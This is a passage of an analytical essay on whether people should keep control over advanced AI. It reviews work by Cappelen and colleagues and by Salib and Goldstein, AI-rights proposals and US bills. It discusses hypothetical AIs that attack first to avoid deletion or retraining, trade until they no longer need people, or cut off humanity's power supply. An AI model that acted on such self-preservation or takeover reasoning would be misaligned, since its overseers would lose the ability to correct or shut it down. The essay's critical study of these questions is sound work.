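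| The strong AI has a 50% chance of failing | 100 million | 4 billion |
| The strong AI has a 1% chance of failing | 100 million | 80 million |
| As in the second row, but without safety measures people carry on after the first disaster until a strong AI kills everyone | 8 billion | 4 billion |

The first row is the case that Cappelen and colleagues describe. The result reverses in the third row because failure has become unlikely enough. In general, if the early disaster is certain, safety measures save lives when the chance of the later one is below

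deaths in the early disaster / deaths in the later disaster = 100 million / 8 billion = 1.25%.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people would meet such a demanding standard, because safety measures depend on fallible programmers, regulators and off-switches. Each step closer to perfection takes more precision than the last, whereas doing damage takes none. More capable AIs could help with safety, but even if they did so as fast as they became more dangerous, the balance would fluctuate, and a single period when safety fell behind might be enough for a disaster.

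The last row is a bigger problem for the argument. In the first three rows, the early disaster ends the danger, as a fall ends a climb. But an AI disaster wouldn't end AI development unless people chose to stop it. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every later climb worse too. But after a disaster, AI developers would still have their computers and everything they had learned, whereas a climber who falls has to start again from the ground. The next failure could easily involve a more powerful AI, with or without safety measures. An early disaster would therefore save lives only if people responded by taking control, and the argument can't support a policy of never taking control.

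Cappelen and colleagues also discuss a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. The police can save only the village. If they do, the first attack will kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but they should obviously save it anyway. Cappelen and colleagues agree that the police should not aim to make the first disaster as small as possible. They reply that the example depends on the attacks being certain, whereas nobody can be certain of an AI catastrophe, and that a small AI disaster might frighten people into preventing a larger one.

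Delay is also valuable in itself. Even if AI were certain to kill everyone, safety measures that postponed this by 30 years would give a steady population of eight billion another 240 billion years of life in total. Somebody might also discover in that time that the catastrophe wasn't certain after all. Cappelen and colleagues warn that safety measures could instead bring the catastrophe forward, because AI that seems safe attracts investment and may become powerful sooner. Some safety work does make AI easier to sell, so people should ask whether a safety measure mainly lets a company release something more dangerous.

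They suggest that anyone who accepts the argument might favour a ban on some AI research or restrictions on hardware. Like Yampolskiy, they give more reason to stop developing advanced AI than to continue without safety measures.

### If control provokes the conflict

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that the present form of control could itself cause a war between people and AIs. AIs are legally property, so their owners may alter or delete them at will, and the police and courts will back the owners. A company has good commercial reasons to use this power, because an AI that shares 40% of its owner's goals is worth less than a replacement that shares 80%. A misaligned AI that can plan ahead therefore has a reason to strike first.

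They model this as a game. To "attack" means to try to permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals. For people, this includes shutting an AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

| | People attack | People leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, people 0 |
| AIs leave people alone | AIs 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

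Both sides would be better off with peace than with war, but each does better by fighting, whatever the other does. If people attack, the AIs get 1,000 by fighting and nothing by holding back. If people don't attack, the AIs get 5,000 by fighting and 3,000 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AIs with punishment doesn't help, because they already expect the worst.

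In this game, trying to control AIs is dangerous for people, but simply giving up control is worse. It means choosing the right-hand column, where the AIs' best move is to attack and people end up with nothing. Salib and Goldstein therefore look for a way to change the payoffs.

The first option is to give AIs a right not to be deleted. Suppose obedient AIs then got a payoff of 1,500 and people got 3,500. The AIs would do better by obeying than by fighting, and people would do better than if they left the AIs alone, so neither would want to change. But this depends on the exact numbers. If a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give up at least 1,000 to keep the AIs obedient. That would leave them with at most 2,999, less than the 3,000 they could get from peace. People would also have to give something up every year to honour the right, so the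 AIs might not trust them to keep doing so.

Trade could give humans and AI a reason to keep the peace, because both sides gain from it and a war would end it. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time that it could use as it liked. To trade like this, the AI would need to be able to make contracts, own what it earned and sue anyone who damaged it, as companies already can. In a simple example where each exchange is worth 3 to each side, each would gain 5,001 after 1,667 exchanges, which is more than it could get from a surprise attack.

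Salib and Goldstein leave out impatience, and say that including it would generally just require more exchanges. But if later gains count for less, even an endless series of exchanges has a limited value, so more exchanges may not be enough. In their example, with one exchange a day, an AI that discounted the future by more than about 20% a year would never find trade better than attack. With one exchange a week, the limit would be about 3%. Larger or more frequent exchanges would make peace easier, but the AI would still have to be fairly patient.

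An AI would also have to trust people. Even with trade, each side should attack if it expects the other to. If lasting peace is worth 6,000 to each side, an AI should choose peace only if it thinks people are at least 50% likely to do the same. If peace is worth 14,000, a 10% chance is enough. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different game, in which peace is stable only while the AI has less to gain from fighting than from cooperating. Salib and Goldstein think granting AIs rights early would help build trust by signaling that people meant to cooperate.

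Some opponents of trying to control AI cite evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. This is good evidence that trade can give rivals a reason not to fight. But all these people needed roughly the same things to live, and none of them could copy themselves or become a thousand times more capable within a few years, as advanced AI might.

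### When AIs no longer need people

Salib and Goldstein apply their argument to AIs of "moderate power", which are too strong for people to control reliably but not strong enough to win a war without losses. Such an AI could often do better by compromising than by fighting. Suppose that a war would destroy 20% of the world's resources and that each side had a 50% chance of winning everything left. Each side could expect 40% of the original resources from fighting, so both would prefer any deal that gave them more than that. A deal that avoided war would leave them the other 20% to bargain over.

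The same calculation works for unequal sides. If the AI's chance of winning is *p* and a war would destroy a share *d* of all resources, the AI should accept any deal that gives it more than

*p* × (1 − *d*).

If the AI had a 99% chance of winning and a war would destroy 20% of the resources at stake, it should settle for anything above about 79%, and people could keep up to 21%. If it had the same chance of winning but the war would destroy only 0.1%, people could keep about 1% at most. That might still be enough to keep everyone alive. But if the AI was certain to win and would lose nothing by fighting, it wouldn't prefer any deal to war.

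People could try to ensure that AIs would have a lot to lose in a war. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced computer chips in an emergency, since people could live without those chips more easily than AIs could. The threat might deter a war but wouldn't solve the underlying problem. It would also work only while people still had power over the factories, so people who had given up all control couldn't make it.

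The benefits of trade also depend on people having something to offer. Salib and Goldstein accept that AIs will probably become better than us at every useful task, but they expect comparative advantage to keep some human work worth buying. Since an AI can copy itself, whether it would buy human work depends on which resource it runs short of. If it is short of chips, it might pay people to maintain its computers, because people can do that work without using chips. If it is short of energy, feeding people would leave it with less, and Salib and Goldstein say its incentive would be to take the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

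They hope that more capable AIs would remove such shortages, perhaps by developing fusion power. That could happen, but an AI with an open-ended goal would run short of something else, and people also need land, water and a cool planet. The argument holds only if the AI would not seek more of anything that people need.

*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) also favours cooperation, but it concedes that people can no longer enforce the arrangement once AI surpasses them. The Cherokee's legal rights similarly failed them because they couldn't enforce those rights. In its case for granting AIs legal personhood, *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that AIs might keep the law among themselves for their own protection. But a legal system that protected AIs from each other might not protect people.

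Giving AIs rights could even make an eventual war worse. An AI of moderate power might trade peacefully for years, use its earnings to become much stronger, and attack once it no longer needed people. Salib and Goldstein admit this but think it is a smaller danger than refusing rights, because in their model refusing leads to war almost at once. That comparison depends on whether the original game describes the future accurately. If people could prevent AIs from reaching moderate power, or could train them not to want a fight, refusing rights wouldn't lead to war.

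Their own remedy relies on a good deal of regulation. AIs would have no right to improve themselves without human oversight, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. The law could forbid them to buy weapons or political influence, and require them to give regulators copies of their programs. Fines would deter AIs because they would then have something to lose. These rules would still be a form of control, though a gentler one than ownership.

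*Against Coercion* comes closer to giving up control. It would give AIs ownership of their programs and of the computers they need to exist, and nobody could ever take this ownership away. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that rights needn't go that far. Rights often conflict, and courts settle these conflicts by weighing the rights against each other and following a fair procedure. People could still switch off a dangerous AI that had rights, much as the police can arrest a person who has rights. The second proposal is safer, because people could correct the mistake if they had granted rights to the wrong AI.

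### Who would be in control

Even successful control is dangerous because somebody has to exercise it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes a dilemma in which a misaligned AGI might take power from humanity, while a fully aligned one would pursue its controllers' goals, even malicious ones. A small group with such an aligned AGI could rule everyone else however it liked, and the paper expresses doubt that any human deserves that much trust.

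The more reliably people can control AI, the more it matters who controls it. Soldiers sometimes refuse orders, as in August 1991, when a coup in Moscow collapsed after elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament. An army of perfectly obedient AIs wouldn't refuse, just as the simulated DeepSeek agent never refused its fraudulent founder.

However, control doesn't have to belong to one person or company. Changes to a powerful AI's goals could require the agreement of several groups that don't trust each other. The internet's address system already works somewhat like this, because at least three of seven officers, who come from different countries, must be present before anyone can use its main security key. Governments could also require developers to train AIs to refuse illegal orders, even from their owners. Salib and Goldstein mention a proposal of this kind for "law-following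 AI".

None of this is foolproof. Officials can conspire, a ruler who controls parliament can make terrible orders legal, and a developer might secretly train an AI to be loyal to him. But these are familiar problems, and people have had some success in dealing with them through elections, courts and a free press. They would have to use these institutions before anyone gained unchecked power, because the institutions might be too weak afterwards.

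Giving up control wouldn't spread power evenly either. Whoever owned the most computers could still run the most AIs, until the AIs stopped obeying. Small groups could also do much more harm. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and it would probably have killed far more with expert help from an AI that nobody monitored.

Concentrated control of AI looks less likely than no control to cause human extinction, because a tyrant also needs air and food, and usually wants people to rule. It would more likely leave nearly everyone else permanently powerless. Someone who thought an endless tyranny would be worse than extinction might still prefer to risk uncontrolled AI, but dividing control among more people is the better response to the fear of tyranny.

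### What people in politics propose

Hardly anyone in politics wants no control over AI. People who oppose regulation mostly want fewer government rules, and expect companies to keep controlling their own products. Companies have good reason to do so, since customers won't pay for an AI that ignores them. Salib and Goldstein point out that the law already lets owners restrict or delete their AIs without special AI regulation.

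*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in 2025, promised to remove "red tape" and discouraged states from passing burdensome laws, but it also called for research into controlling AI and for government tests of whether the most advanced models threaten national security. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely. He said he agreed that safety rules were needed but thought the bill was a poor way to provide them. A year later, he signed a narrower law.

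These opponents may still be wrong about how much regulation safety requires. A company controls its AI for its own benefit, and if a catastrophe kills people who never bought its product, others bear most of the harm. Competition can also lead the company to check its AI less than it would like. But this disagreement is about who should control AI and how strictly, and people can oppose a particular rule without supporting the absence of all control.

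The main proposals in the US Congress in December 2026 are stricter. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) lists three, none of which has become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the mildest in one respect, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make companies get approval before they release an advanced model.

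The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer, would go furthest. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. The government could also require limits on how fast AI's capabilities grow, which would address the danger Cappelen and colleagues describe, that safety measures will merely let AI become more powerful. But most of the act's provisions would not take effect for 18 months, and companies can train several generations of models in that time.

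People at the far end of the range want a ban. Yampolskiy would consider temporary halts and partial bans on some types of AI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that people could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it. This is a lower standard than Yampolskiy's demand for proof, and scientists could in principle meet it.

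A ban would need more enforcement than any of the bills would, because governments would have to watch the factories that make advanced chips and the data centres that use them, including those in other countries. Salib and Goldstein say that forbidding dangerously misaligned AIs might be wise if it were feasible, but they see political and strategic obstacles. They designed their scheme of rights for a world where such AIs appear anyway.
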